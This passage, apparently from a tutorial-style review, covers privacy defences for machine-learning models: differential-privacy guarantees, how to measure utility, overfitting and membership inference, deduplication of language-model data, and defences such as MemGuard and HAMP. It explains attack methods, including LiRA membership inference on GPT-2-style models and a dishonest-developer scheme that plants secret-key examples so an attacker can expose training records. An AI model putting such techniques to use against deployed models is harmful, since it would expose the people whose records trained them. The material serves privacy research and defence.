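The two methods nearly agree at ε = 1 but are far apart at ε = 8, where a hospital that published only ε and δ could promise its patients almost nothing, even if its algorithm in fact limited an attacker to 7.7%. The lower figures apply only if the algorithm's whole curve is at least as protective as the Gaussian one. They also apply to attacks other than membership inference. If an attacker had a 0.1% chance of guessing Anna's missing genetic marker or reconstructing her record before seeing the model, the same limit applies to the chance of success afterwards.

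Knolle and colleagues checked limits of this kind on electrocardiograms and mammograms by training models at several values of ε. Stronger protection reduced the attack's success for all patients, including the most exposed. At ε = 1, however, the attack's AUC for some patients was higher than the guarantee seemed to permit. The guarantee still held, because it covered single records and many patients had contributed several. If a patient has k records, a guarantee of ε for each one can weaken to kε for the patient, with a larger δ as well. The mammography patients averaged between 18 and 19 images each, so ε = 1 per image could guarantee a patient almost no protection. To protect a patient, the training algorithm has to limit the combined influence of all their records, which generally requires more noise for the same ε.

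Differential privacy can also change how the remaining leakage is distributed across records. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) examined synthetic text from language models trained on private records. Without privacy noise, most records in the groups studied leaked some information. Adding noise changed the overall leakage and concentrated what remained in a small share of the records. Two releases with the same average AUC could differ greatly in the exposure of their most exposed tenth of records, and the exposed records varied between releases.

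## Measuring usefulness: what it means for accuracy to stay intact

Averages also hide problems when researchers measure how useful a protected model is. Most comparisons of defences report top-label accuracy, or how often the model's first choice is right. Zhao and colleagues measured utility only this way, and mentioned computational overhead only as something their method could include. Top-label accuracy doesn't reflect how confident the model was or which patients it got wrong, so a defence can do serious damage without changing it much.

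### What the confidences are for

Suppose the hospital's classifier sorts 1,000 new leukaemia patients and gets 900 right, and a specialist has time to review 100 of them. If the classifier's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, its 100 least confident predictions might include 80 of the 100 errors, leaving 20 unreviewed. If a defence removes the confidence scores, or scrambles them while keeping every top label, accuracy is still 90%, but the specialist has to pick patients at random and about 90 errors go unreviewed.

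Besides letting a model abstain on doubtful cases, the confidence vector provides probability estimates and a way to rank patients. The estimates are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Researchers measure ranking with a diagnostic AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. A model can do one of these well without the others. If it gave every patient the overall frequencies of the three leukaemia types as probabilities, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. If a defence halved every probability of a disease, the AUC would stay the same but the probabilities would be wrong.

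In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues measured calibration and ranking on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. They trained networks with and without DP-SGD from several starting points, which were either random parameters or parameters from earlier training on other images (pretraining). Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and the actual frequency.

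| Starting point | AUC, no privacy | AUC, ε ≤ 1 | Calibration error, no privacy | Calibration error, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9% | 52.1% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
| Pretraining on everyday photographs | 84.6% | 66.8% | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Pretraining on chest X-rays | 87.1% | 82.1% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

Differential privacy lowered both the AUC and the calibration error in every row. Judged by calibration alone, all three models would seem to have improved, and the best private model would appear to be the one whose rankings were barely better than guessing.

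*TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated how useful confidences are to the people who act on them. It gave nine models invented business cases, such as claims about late parcels, and simulated a dispatcher who used the models' outputs. The dispatcher incurred a penalty of 10 units for sending a case to the wrong place and 2 for requesting a trusted review. In all 27 combinations of model and task, the dispatcher's average penalty was 10–76% lower with the full output than with the label alone. The full output also leaked more, as an attacker choosing between two possible hidden causes of a problem was right 63–75% of the time with it and 51–58% with the label. The attack targeted the case under review, not the training data, but a defence against membership inference that hides confidences would withhold the same information from the dispatcher.

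### Small groups and rare classes

Overall accuracy can also stay nearly level while accuracy for a particular group drops sharply. Suppose a defence reduces accuracy from 80% to 40% for a group that makes up 2% of patients. Among 10,000 patients, 200 belong to the group, and the model now gets 80 of them right instead of 160. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points if results for the other 9,800 patients stay the same, and it does not change if the model gets 80 more of those patients right.

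Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that DP-SGD can cause losses of this kind. In one experiment on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, they cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. Without DP-SGD, the network recognised 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. If 8s were as rare among new images as in the training data, that 20-point loss would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

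Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%. A random batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, so the network depended on their long gradients to learn the digit. The researchers suggest that with noise alone, these gradients were still long enough to stand out from the noise. With clipping alone, the shortened gradients could still adjust parts of the network that the other digits did not affect. With both, the shortened gradients were too weak to overcome the noise, and longer training did not close the gap.

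Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses in accuracy for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, both rare in their training data. They also trained models to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with a weaker privacy guarantee. The private and ordinary models had nearly the same overall accuracy, about 18%. But the private model was worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for users with very small ones.

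A large medical study seemed to contradict this work. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained a network on 153,502 chest X-rays and tested it on 39,809 others. The average AUC over eight diagnoses was 89.7% without privacy, 87.4% at ε = 7.89 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29. At ε = 7.89, the drop for each diagnosis had almost no correlation with the number of X-rays that showed it (r = 0.06). The smallest age group did not suffer most either:

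| Age | Share of training images | AUC, no privacy | AUC, ε = 7.89 | AUC, ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| 30–59 | 27.6% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 85.2% |
| 60–69 | 24.0% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 83.0% |
| 70–79 | 31.8% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| 80 and over | 13.8% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 81.3% |

The researchers concluded that private training largely did not amplify discrimination. They suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read, partly because they cooperate better during the exam. The losses were still unequal. At ε = 0.29, the AUC fell by 5.2 points for patients under 30 and by 7.1 points for patients in their seventies, who were the largest group. The AUC also tended to fall most for the diagnoses on which the ordinary model did worst.

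Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that accuracy fell most in classes where it was already lower. Their private model still recognised reptiles well in wildlife photographs, although reptiles were fairly rare. A theoretical paper, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), helps explain the pattern. It derives error bounds in which a group's loss depends on how distinctive its features are, how strongly clipping affects it and its share of the data. A small group with clear X-rays can therefore lose less than a large group with unclear ones.

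Pretraining probably explains more of the difference. The 2024 network was pretrained on 210,652 chest X-rays from another source. In the 2026 comparison of starting points, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues calculated the AUC separately by sex and age group. Going from no privacy to ε ≤ 1 lowered the AUC of the worst-served group by 5.9 points after pretraining on chest X-rays, but by 17.7 points after pretraining on everyday photographs. So the reassuring 2024 result may not carry over to a hospital without a closely related dataset for pretraining.

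The choice of fairness measure also matters. For networks trained from random parameters, privacy protection narrowed the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served age groups from 4.8 to 3.6 points. But the private model was close to guessing for every group, with an AUC of 49.8% for the worst-served one, so the smaller gap was not a gain in fairness. A study that reports a gap should therefore also report the model's performance on the worst-served group.

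In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) compared such measures on six datasets at ε = 5. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six. It significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four datasets and the AUC gap on a different but overlapping four. On income data, only the accuracy gap between men and women grew, while on employment data, only the AUC gap between people with and without impaired vision grew. De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) had suggested that the unequal harm mostly disappears if researchers tune the training settings for the private model instead of copying them from the ordinary one. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning raised accuracy on every dataset but removed the added accuracy gap on only one of the four datasets where that gap had widened.

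Part of the harm comes from how DP-SGD clips gradients, which researchers can change. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a lower bound on a clipping limit that adjusts during training, so that the limit cannot shrink so far that it suppresses the gradients of minority groups. This improved accuracy for the worst-served class. Such changes are especially important because the people who most need protection may also lose the most accuracy from it. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) notes that underrepresented groups are often more exposed to membership inference.

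There is still little medical evidence on how differential privacy affects different groups of patients. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and lists only five that examined this, three of them with Tayebi Arasteh as first author. Several of the studies reported wider gaps between groups under differential privacy. The size of a hospital's dataset or of its minority groups does not show which groups will lose accuracy, so the hospital has to test each group.

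### Extra data, computing and time

Some defences keep accuracy high but need more computing. DP-SGD trains slowly because it handles each example's gradient separately. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's wildlife experiment, ordinary training took 8 hours and private training about four days. They could do only one full private run, so slow training may also have reduced accuracy. Tuning multiplies the work. On their smaller datasets, Demelius and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for ordinary training and 384 for DP-SGD. Each extra run on the private data can also leak a little more information, and the stated ε often doesn't include this leakage.

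Other defences need more data. The chest X-ray pretraining that worked well in 2026 used 153,255 images of other patients, and the privacy guarantee did not cover them. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran the pretraining itself under differential privacy, at ε = 7.93, the final private models lost about 5 more points of AUC. A claim that privacy reduced accuracy only slightly is therefore incomplete without saying whose data the pretraining used and whether the guarantee protects them.

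A defence can also slow down answers. Running ten models for every query takes about ten times as much computing. Hiding the confidence scores may leave more cases waiting for human review. With one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, the dispatcher sent about 12% of cases to review when it had only the label and 5% when it had the full output.

### Showing that accuracy is unchanged

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two models are equally accurate. In a second experiment, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a network to detect pancreatic cancer on 975 CT scans. On 325 test scans, the AUC was 99.70% without privacy protection and 99.28% at ε = 8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with cancer and one without, in which the model ranks the patient with cancer higher.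 The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.30% to 0.72%. The data are compatible both with no real loss of accuracy and with a more than twofold increase in ranking errors.

Even large tests leave room for chance. Suppose two models are both truly 90% accurate and each faces its own set of 10,000 test cases. In 95% of such comparisons, their measured accuracies will differ by no more than

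$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0083,$$

or about 0.8 points. This is also the size of the overall loss in the invented example above, so a significance test on overall accuracy could easily miss a group whose accuracy had halved. A test on the group's 200 members alone would catch it, since chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 points there and the actual drop was 40.

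Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 10,000 cases, only the ordinary model is right on 190 and only the protected model is right on 110. The loss is again 0.8 points, but its 95% confidence interval now runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, which excludes zero.

Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to show that a defence preserves accuracy. Before seeing any results, they fix a margin, the largest loss they would accept, so that they can't choose one just above the loss they find. They then calculate a confidence interval for the loss, and call the protected model non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the observed loss is zero. With two separate test sets of 10,000 cases each, the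 upper end of the interval is 0.8 points and the model passes. With test sets of 1,000, it is 2.6 points and the model fails. Researchers who use small test sets can therefore easily report no significant difference, even when they can't demonstrate non-inferiority.

Yang and colleagues used this method to test whether a label alone could replace the full output. They set the margin at 0.1 cost units per case, equivalent to one extra wrong decision per hundred cases, and compared the two outputs on the same 288 test cases for each model. The label alone was non-inferior for six of the nine models in a task where the dispatcher could request one clarifying check, at a cost, before acting, and for none in the other two tasks.

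Passing the test depends heavily on the margin. For one model in the clarification task, the average cost with the label alone was 0.111. Since costs cannot fall below zero, a richer output could have lowered this by at most 0.111, barely more than the margin of 0.1, so the test could hardly have detected a loss that mattered. A margin should be small compared with the costs or errors being measured.

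Non-inferiority is much harder to establish for small groups. For a group with 80% accuracy and a margin of 5 points, each of two separate test sets needs about 500 group members even if the observed loss is zero. If the group makes up 2% of patients, each set needs about 25,000 patients. The interval also applies only to the models tested. Another run of DP-SGD would add different noise and produce a different model, so a claim about the training method needs several runs.

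The table lists common measures of utility and the damage that each can miss.

| Utility measure | What a defence can damage without the measure showing it |
|---|---|
| Top-label accuracy | The confidences, and accuracy for small groups and rare classes |
| Calibration error | The ability to tell patients with a disease from those without it |
| Diagnostic AUC | The stated probabilities, if their order stays the same |
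| Gap between groups | Accuracy for everyone, if all groups lose about equally |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group | Accuracy for the other groups, and for any group that nobody defined |
| Cost in a fixed task | Any other use of the output |
| All of the above | Training time, speed of answers and the need for extra data |

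## Leakage that comes from overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training records along with patterns that hold for everyone. These details make the training records easier to recognise but do not help with new cases, so removing them can improve both privacy and accuracy. Khalil and colleagues improved both when they added weak regularisation to their Purchase100 model. The protection a developer can get this way depends on how much of the leakage comes from overfitting.

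### Guessing from correct answers

In an attack even simpler than the loss threshold, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model predicts the correct label. To use it on Anna, the attacker needs her record, her true type of leukaemia and one query to the hospital's classifier.

The attack is right about the members whom the model classifies correctly and about the non-members whom it misclassifies. If there are equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

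$$\tfrac12\,a_{\text{train}}+\tfrac12\,(1-a_{\text{test}})=\tfrac12+\frac{a_{\text{train}}-a_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

where a_train and a_test are the model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. If the classifier is right about 100% of its training patients and 80% of new ones, the attack is 60% accurate. A defence that never changes a predicted label cannot reduce this figure.

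The attack is too imprecise to identify anyone with confidence. In this example, it flags every member as a member but also flags 80% of non-members, so only 56% of those it flags are members.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved a more general result. They measure an attack by its advantage, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Suppose the model's loss on any record lies between 0 and some limit B. Their attacker looks up the loss ℓ on a record and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B, so a badly predicted record usually counts as new. The attacker gives this answer more often for real non-members than for members, and the difference is the advantage:

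$$\text{Adv}=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[\ell]-\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[\ell]}{B}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this attack is the same as the previous one, and its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. A classifier with a large gap therefore leaks membership whatever data it was trained on.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that when a training algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy, no membership attack can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. The label attack's advantage equals the generalisation gap, so the same limit applies to the gap. At ε = 0.1, training and test accuracy can differ by at most 10.5 percentage points on average. Strong differential privacy rules out severe overfitting, but it does not ensure that either accuracy is high.

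An attacker who sees confidences can usually do better than the label attack. Yeom and colleagues also tested an attack that flags a record as training data if its loss is below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. This attack needs one query and no shadow models. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes that networks overfit badly, 87% of the records it flagged were training data, compared with over 99% for the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. On MNIST digits, where networks hardly overfit, the figures were 50.5% and 51.7%, so both attacks were close to guessing.

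### Measures against overfitting

Several standard techniques reduce overfitting. Early stopping ends training before the model starts to learn the accidental details. Weight decay, listed as regularisation in the Purchase100 table, penalises large parameters. Data augmentation trains the model on altered versions of each example, such as rotated or rescaled photographs, so it is less likely to learn the exact original.

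Khalil and colleagues tested most of these on CIFAR-10 photographs as well as on shopping records. The gap in the table is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the advantage of an attack that uses the model's confidence scores, also in percentage points.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
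| No defence | 99.97% | 87.91% | 12.1 | 22.1 |
| Early stopping | 99.97% | 87.93% | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| Weak weight decay | 99.99% | 91.46% | 8.5 | 19.1 |
| Moderate weight decay | 99.95% | 89.61% | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Weak weight decay, 25% dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| Weak weight decay, 50% dropout | 91.97% | 84.89% | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Strong weight decay | 60.35% | 59.71% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.47% | 13.5 | 37.0 |
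| DP-SGD, ε = 4.95 | 59.51% | 59.55% | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Weak weight decay with 25% dropout raised test accuracy by almost four points and cut the attack's advantage by almost a third. Early stopping made hardly any difference here, but on the shopping records it improved both accuracy and privacy and shortened training from 1,201 seconds to 200. A defence that lowers accuracy should at least protect better than early stopping, which Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, recommend as a baseline for testing other defences because it takes so little computation.

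Khalil and colleagues recommend augmentation too but did not measure its effect on leakage. An attacker who knows which alterations the developer used can try them on a target record, so augmentation may protect less than the smaller gap suggests.

Label smoothing shows that not every technique of this kind protects privacy. It trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the right label. On the shopping records, it raised test accuracy by one percentage point but also raised the attack's AUC from 57.3% to 59.4%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy and greatly increased leakage. Khalil and colleagues suggest that it leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's predictions on training examples. The attack's advantage was almost three times the gap, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have missed most of the leakage.

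More training data also reduces overfitting, because a model of fixed size can memorise only so much. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated this limit for GPT-style language models by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the researchers trained models on real text, memorisation of individual passages grew until this capacity was full. With still more text, memorisation declined and the models began to predict new text better.

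They then attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a loss threshold. They scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of members found with the share of texts flagged as members that really were. Guessing scores about 50% in their tests. The attack scored 96% when the model had trained on 19 million short texts, 71% with 77 million and 55% with 171 million. But a hospital may be unable to get more patients' records to train on.

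### When regularisation starts to cost accuracy

Test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the generalisation gap. Regularisation usually lowers both training accuracy and the gap, so it improves test accuracy when the gap shrinks by more than training accuracy falls.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding weak weight decay and 25% dropout to the undefended network lowered training accuracy by only 0.1 points and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 4 points. Raising dropout from 25% to 50% halved the attack's advantage, but it lowered training accuracy by almost 8 points and test accuracy by about 7, so the gap narrowed by only 1 point. With strong weight decay, the network could no longer learn even its training images properly. It leaked almost nothing, but it was as inaccurate as the DP-SGD model and had no privacy guarantee.

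A developer who tunes regularisation for accuracy alone will stop near peak accuracy, which in this comparison came at 25% dropout. Up to that point, privacy improves with no loss of accuracy. At the peak, however, the attack still had an advantage of 15 points, and adding more dropout to reduce it further lowered accuracy.

The best number of passes through the training data also depends on how much data the developer has. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models with 146 million parameters trained on only 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) predicted new text best after 59 passes. More passes generally increase leakage, but stopping long before the 59th to protect privacy would have made these models less accurate.

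### Removing duplicates from language-model data

Language models learn to predict the next token of a text, often from automatically collected web pages. If a passage appears on many pages, the model trains on it many times, even in a single pass through the data. Removing the copies was an early measure that seemed to improve privacy without reducing accuracy.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. One 61-word passage about wedding decorations appeared in it 61,036 times. The researchers cleaned C4 in two ways. The first deleted repeated strings of at least 50 tokens, and the second removed near-duplicate documents. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens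 that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass of training, the models trained on cleaned data copied about a tenth as much text as the original model, or less. Lee and colleagues measured usefulness by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Overall perplexity was no worse after cleaning and in some cases up to 10% lower. The cleaned models did worse only on test texts that had copies in the original training data, where the original model could rely on memory.

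Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a language model's copying of a passage rises much faster than the number of times the passage appears in its training data. A passage that appeared ten times turned up in generated text about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. They also generated a million texts from each of two models by Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original C4 dataset reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained on C4 with repeated strings removed reproduced 68,090.

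Deduplication did much less to stop membership inference on the passages that the models still reproduced. Kandpal and colleagues tested how well these could be told apart from newly composed text. A test that compared the model with a second language model had an AUC of 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after it. Two cruder tests became weaker, with the AUC of one falling from 0.86 to 0.68. The few passages still reproduced after deduplication may be unusual ones that are easy to recognise, so the AUCs before and after may come from different kinds of text.

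For passages that appeared only once, all three tests had an AUC close to that of guessing. This average was again misleading, because at a false positive rate of 0.1% the best test still found 10% of these passages, a hundred times the rate expected by chance.

Deduplication soon became common. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that only two larger language models were trained without it, among those whose developers had described the training data in enough detail to tell. The paper describes the reduced leakage as a good reason to deduplicate even if predictions do not improve.

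Deduplication can also make models slightly worse. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, further deduplication of C4 raised test loss. However, the test texts came from ordinary C4, which favoured models trained on ordinary C4, so this is weak evidence that deduplication itself makes models worse. Some tasks, such as answering factual questions from memory, do depend on repetition, but Lee and colleagues did not test these.

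A bigger problem is that filters miss altered copies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated data memorise less, but pointed out that any method fast enough for such large datasets leaves some duplicates behind. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much this matters by planting ten copies each of 100-token passages in books and further training an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books.

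| Planted text | AUC of membership test |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in each altered copy | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in each altered copy | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Changing four evenly spaced tokens was enough to get past a filter for repeated 50-token strings. Such near-copies are common. In the Pile, a widely used training dataset, almost 30% of duplicated passages also had a version that differed by at most four tokens. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) describes later results from this research, in which copies with 10% of their text changed had 60–80% of the effect of exact copies on memorisation. A hospital that trains a language model on clinical notes could easily have this problem, because staff often copy a patient's earlier note and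 edit a few words.

### Models with a small gap that still leak

A large gap proves that a model leaks, but a model with a small gap can leak too. Suppose the hospital's classifier gets four unusual patients right only because it trained on them, and treats all other patients exactly as if they were new. Four out of 4,000 is a gap of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. An attacker could still identify the four almost perfectly.

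Yeom and colleagues designed an extreme case in which a model generalises well but still exposes nearly everyone. It requires a dishonest developer who shares a few secret keys with the attacker. Each key converts a record x into a random-looking input F(x) and a random-looking label G(x).

1. For every patient and every key, the developer adds the example F(x), with the label G(x), to the training data.
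2. The network memorises these strange examples while learning its normal task.
3. To test whether Anna is a member, the attacker computes F for her record with each key and submits the results to the model. If every answer matches G, the attacker declares her a member.

Real patients' records almost never look like the strange inputs, so the model behaves normally in use. In a mathematical version of the scheme, with k keys, n training records and inputs d bits long, the secret behaviour adds at most

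$$\frac{k\,n\,B}{2^{d}}+\mu$$

to the generalisation gap, where μ is the chance that a random person from the population is already in the training data. With three keys, 4,000 patients, 64-bit records and B = 1, the first term is less than one in a quadrillion.

The scheme also worked on real image networks. With three keys and large enough networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rigged networks were between 1.4 and 4.7 points less accurate than honest ones. In the larger MNIST networks, the gap between training and test accuracy was below two points. The label attack would therefore have been less than 51% accurate against a model that revealed almost its whole training set.

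Models can memorise unusual records even when developers do not plant such examples. Khalil and colleagues looked for these records in their most accurate CIFAR-10 network, which used weak weight decay and 25% dropout. They picked out the training images that an attack could identify at a false positive rate of 1%, and plotted the network's internal representations of them. Most lay at the edge of their class, far from typical examples. They included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a blue sky and a man riding a horse.

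The researchers also mapped which pixels had most influenced each prediction. For typical images, these pixels showed the object itself. For the exposed ones, they often showed incidental details, such as the red net, the tail light of a car or the people on a truck. Regularisation had improved the network overall but had not stopped it from learning these details. Memorising unusual examples may help a model with similar rare cases. If so, removing the memorisation would reduce accuracy.

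### Language models that see each text once

Developers of large language models often train on most of their text only once, so the models have little opportunity to overfit. Most attacks on such models perform barely better than guessing in fair tests, but this could be because the attacks are weak. LiRA is a stronger attack, but training its reference models at this scale takes a lot of compute.

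Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test membership inference on language models. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and had 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each was trained for a single pass on about 20 tokens of C4 per parameter. They ran the LiRA attack on each model size, using 128 reference models.

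| Parameters | Attack AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack did better than random guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. The researchers had expected roughly equal results across sizes, since the amount of training data grew with the model, and they could not fully explain why the results varied irregularly. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more.

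The attack could identify few texts with confidence. For the model with 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members. Even at this strict threshold, 287 of them were not members. The other 713 were only 0.01% of the roughly 7 million texts the model had trained on. The training sets were also random halves of a fixed pool, a design that Jälkö and colleagues found can overstate leakage.

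Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be more exposed. But the attack's result for a given text often changed with the random order of the training data, so a developer could not reliably use these tendencies to decide which texts to protect.

Identifiable texts were still hard to extract. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 correctly identified texts and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. *Leak It* found that a text can also be easy to extract but hard to identify, so a developer has to test for each attack separately.

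Training on the same data more than once increased leakage, even when the total amount of training stayed the same. A model with 44 million parameters had an attack AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its full dataset, and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Over ten passes, the AUC for the model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. More data did not always reduce leakage. With a single pass, the attack on that model had its highest AUC, 0.753, when the dataset had about a million texts, and was less successful when the dataset was much smaller or much larger. A model gets few updates from one pass through a very small dataset, so it probably has little chance to memorise anything.

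Larger commercial models may leak less about typical texts, because their developers train them on far more data per parameter. Morris and colleagues predict that a loss-threshold attack will do no better than guessing on the average text once a model has been trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which they say is true of all contemporary language models. They checked their formula only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and a loss threshold is a much weaker attack than LiRA. The prediction also concerns only the average text, so someone whose unusual medical history appears on several web pages in slightly different words can't rely on it.

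## Defences that promise unchanged predictions, and how they fared under stronger attacks

Regularisation and deduplication reduce leakage only up to a point, and DP-SGD usually makes a model much less accurate. Many researchers have therefore looked for defences that stop membership inference and leave the model's predictions as good as before. Most of these defences are empirical, which means their designers show that known attacks fail but have no proof that new ones will. Some change a trained model's outputs, and others change how the model learns.

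### Different confidences, same label

Shokri and colleagues' attack feeds a model's confidence vector for a record into a second classifier, which predicts whether the record was in the training data. Like other neural networks, this classifier makes mistakes when given inputs with small, carefully chosen changes. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses this weakness to defend models that are already trained.

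1. The hospital trains its own membership classifier to imitate the attacker's.
2. When a query arrives, MemGuard looks for a small change to the confidence vector that makes this classifier output 0.5, a pure guess. The most likely label has to stay the same, and the confidences still have to add up to 1.
3. MemGuard applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion of the confidences within a chosen budget.

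Jia and colleagues expected a change that fools the hospital's classifier to usually fool the attacker's too. They insisted on unchanged labels because in finance or healthcare "even 1% loss of the label accuracy may be intolerable". In their tests, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the best of six attacks was right 50.3% of the time on Texas100, a benchmark made from the Texas hospital discharge data, and 50.1% on Location30, a dataset of places people had visited.

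*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) introduced HAMP, a defence that works both during and after training. Ordinary training pushes the model towards 100% confidence in the right class. HAMP sets a lower target, such as 60%, spreads the rest evenly over the other classes and penalises confident predictions. Once the model is in use, HAMP also replaces its confidence scores. It runs the model on a random input, which usually gets unconfident scores, and rearranges those scores to match the ranking of the real ones. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a patient 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 for the three types of leukaemia, and gives the random input 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The doctor then sees 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ranking of the diagnoses is unchanged, but the numbers come from the random input, so the doctor cannot use them to pick out doubtful cases.

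Across five datasets, HAMP lowered the best attack's average true positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 13.48% to 0.8%, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.46 points. Chen and Pattabiraman tested it more carefully than Jia and colleagues had tested MemGuard, using nine attacks, including LiRA with reference models that had the same defence.

A later defence, Diffence, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, changes the input instead. A generative model re-creates each image before it reaches the classifier, so a training image no longer arrives in exactly the form the classifier was trained on. Diffence also aims to keep every predicted label unchanged.

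### A floor that no change to the confidences can lower

If a defence keeps every predicted label, it cannot affect an attacker who looks only at labels. The simplest such attack guesses "member" whenever the predicted label is right, and its accuracy is 50% plus half the generalisation gap. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call this the gap attack in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*. One Texas100 model in the MemGuard experiments correctly classified 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new ones, so the gap attack should be about 74% accurate against it, with or without MemGuard. A best attack accuracy of 50.3% could only mean that stronger attacks had not been tried.

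Song and Mittal tried an attack that was 74.2% accurate both with and without MemGuard. On the location records, their best attack against MemGuard was 69.1% accurate. Without MemGuard, the best attacks on the two datasets reached 79.4% and 81.1%, so the defence reduced the leakage but left most of it in place.

The original tests had missed this because four of the six attacks ignored the defence. In the other two, the attacker knew that the confidences contained noise and tried to counter it by rounding them to one decimal place or making the attack classifier more robust. Neither attacker took the obvious step of running MemGuard on shadow models and learning from the results. An adaptive attack, by contrast, assumes that the attacker fully knows the defence.

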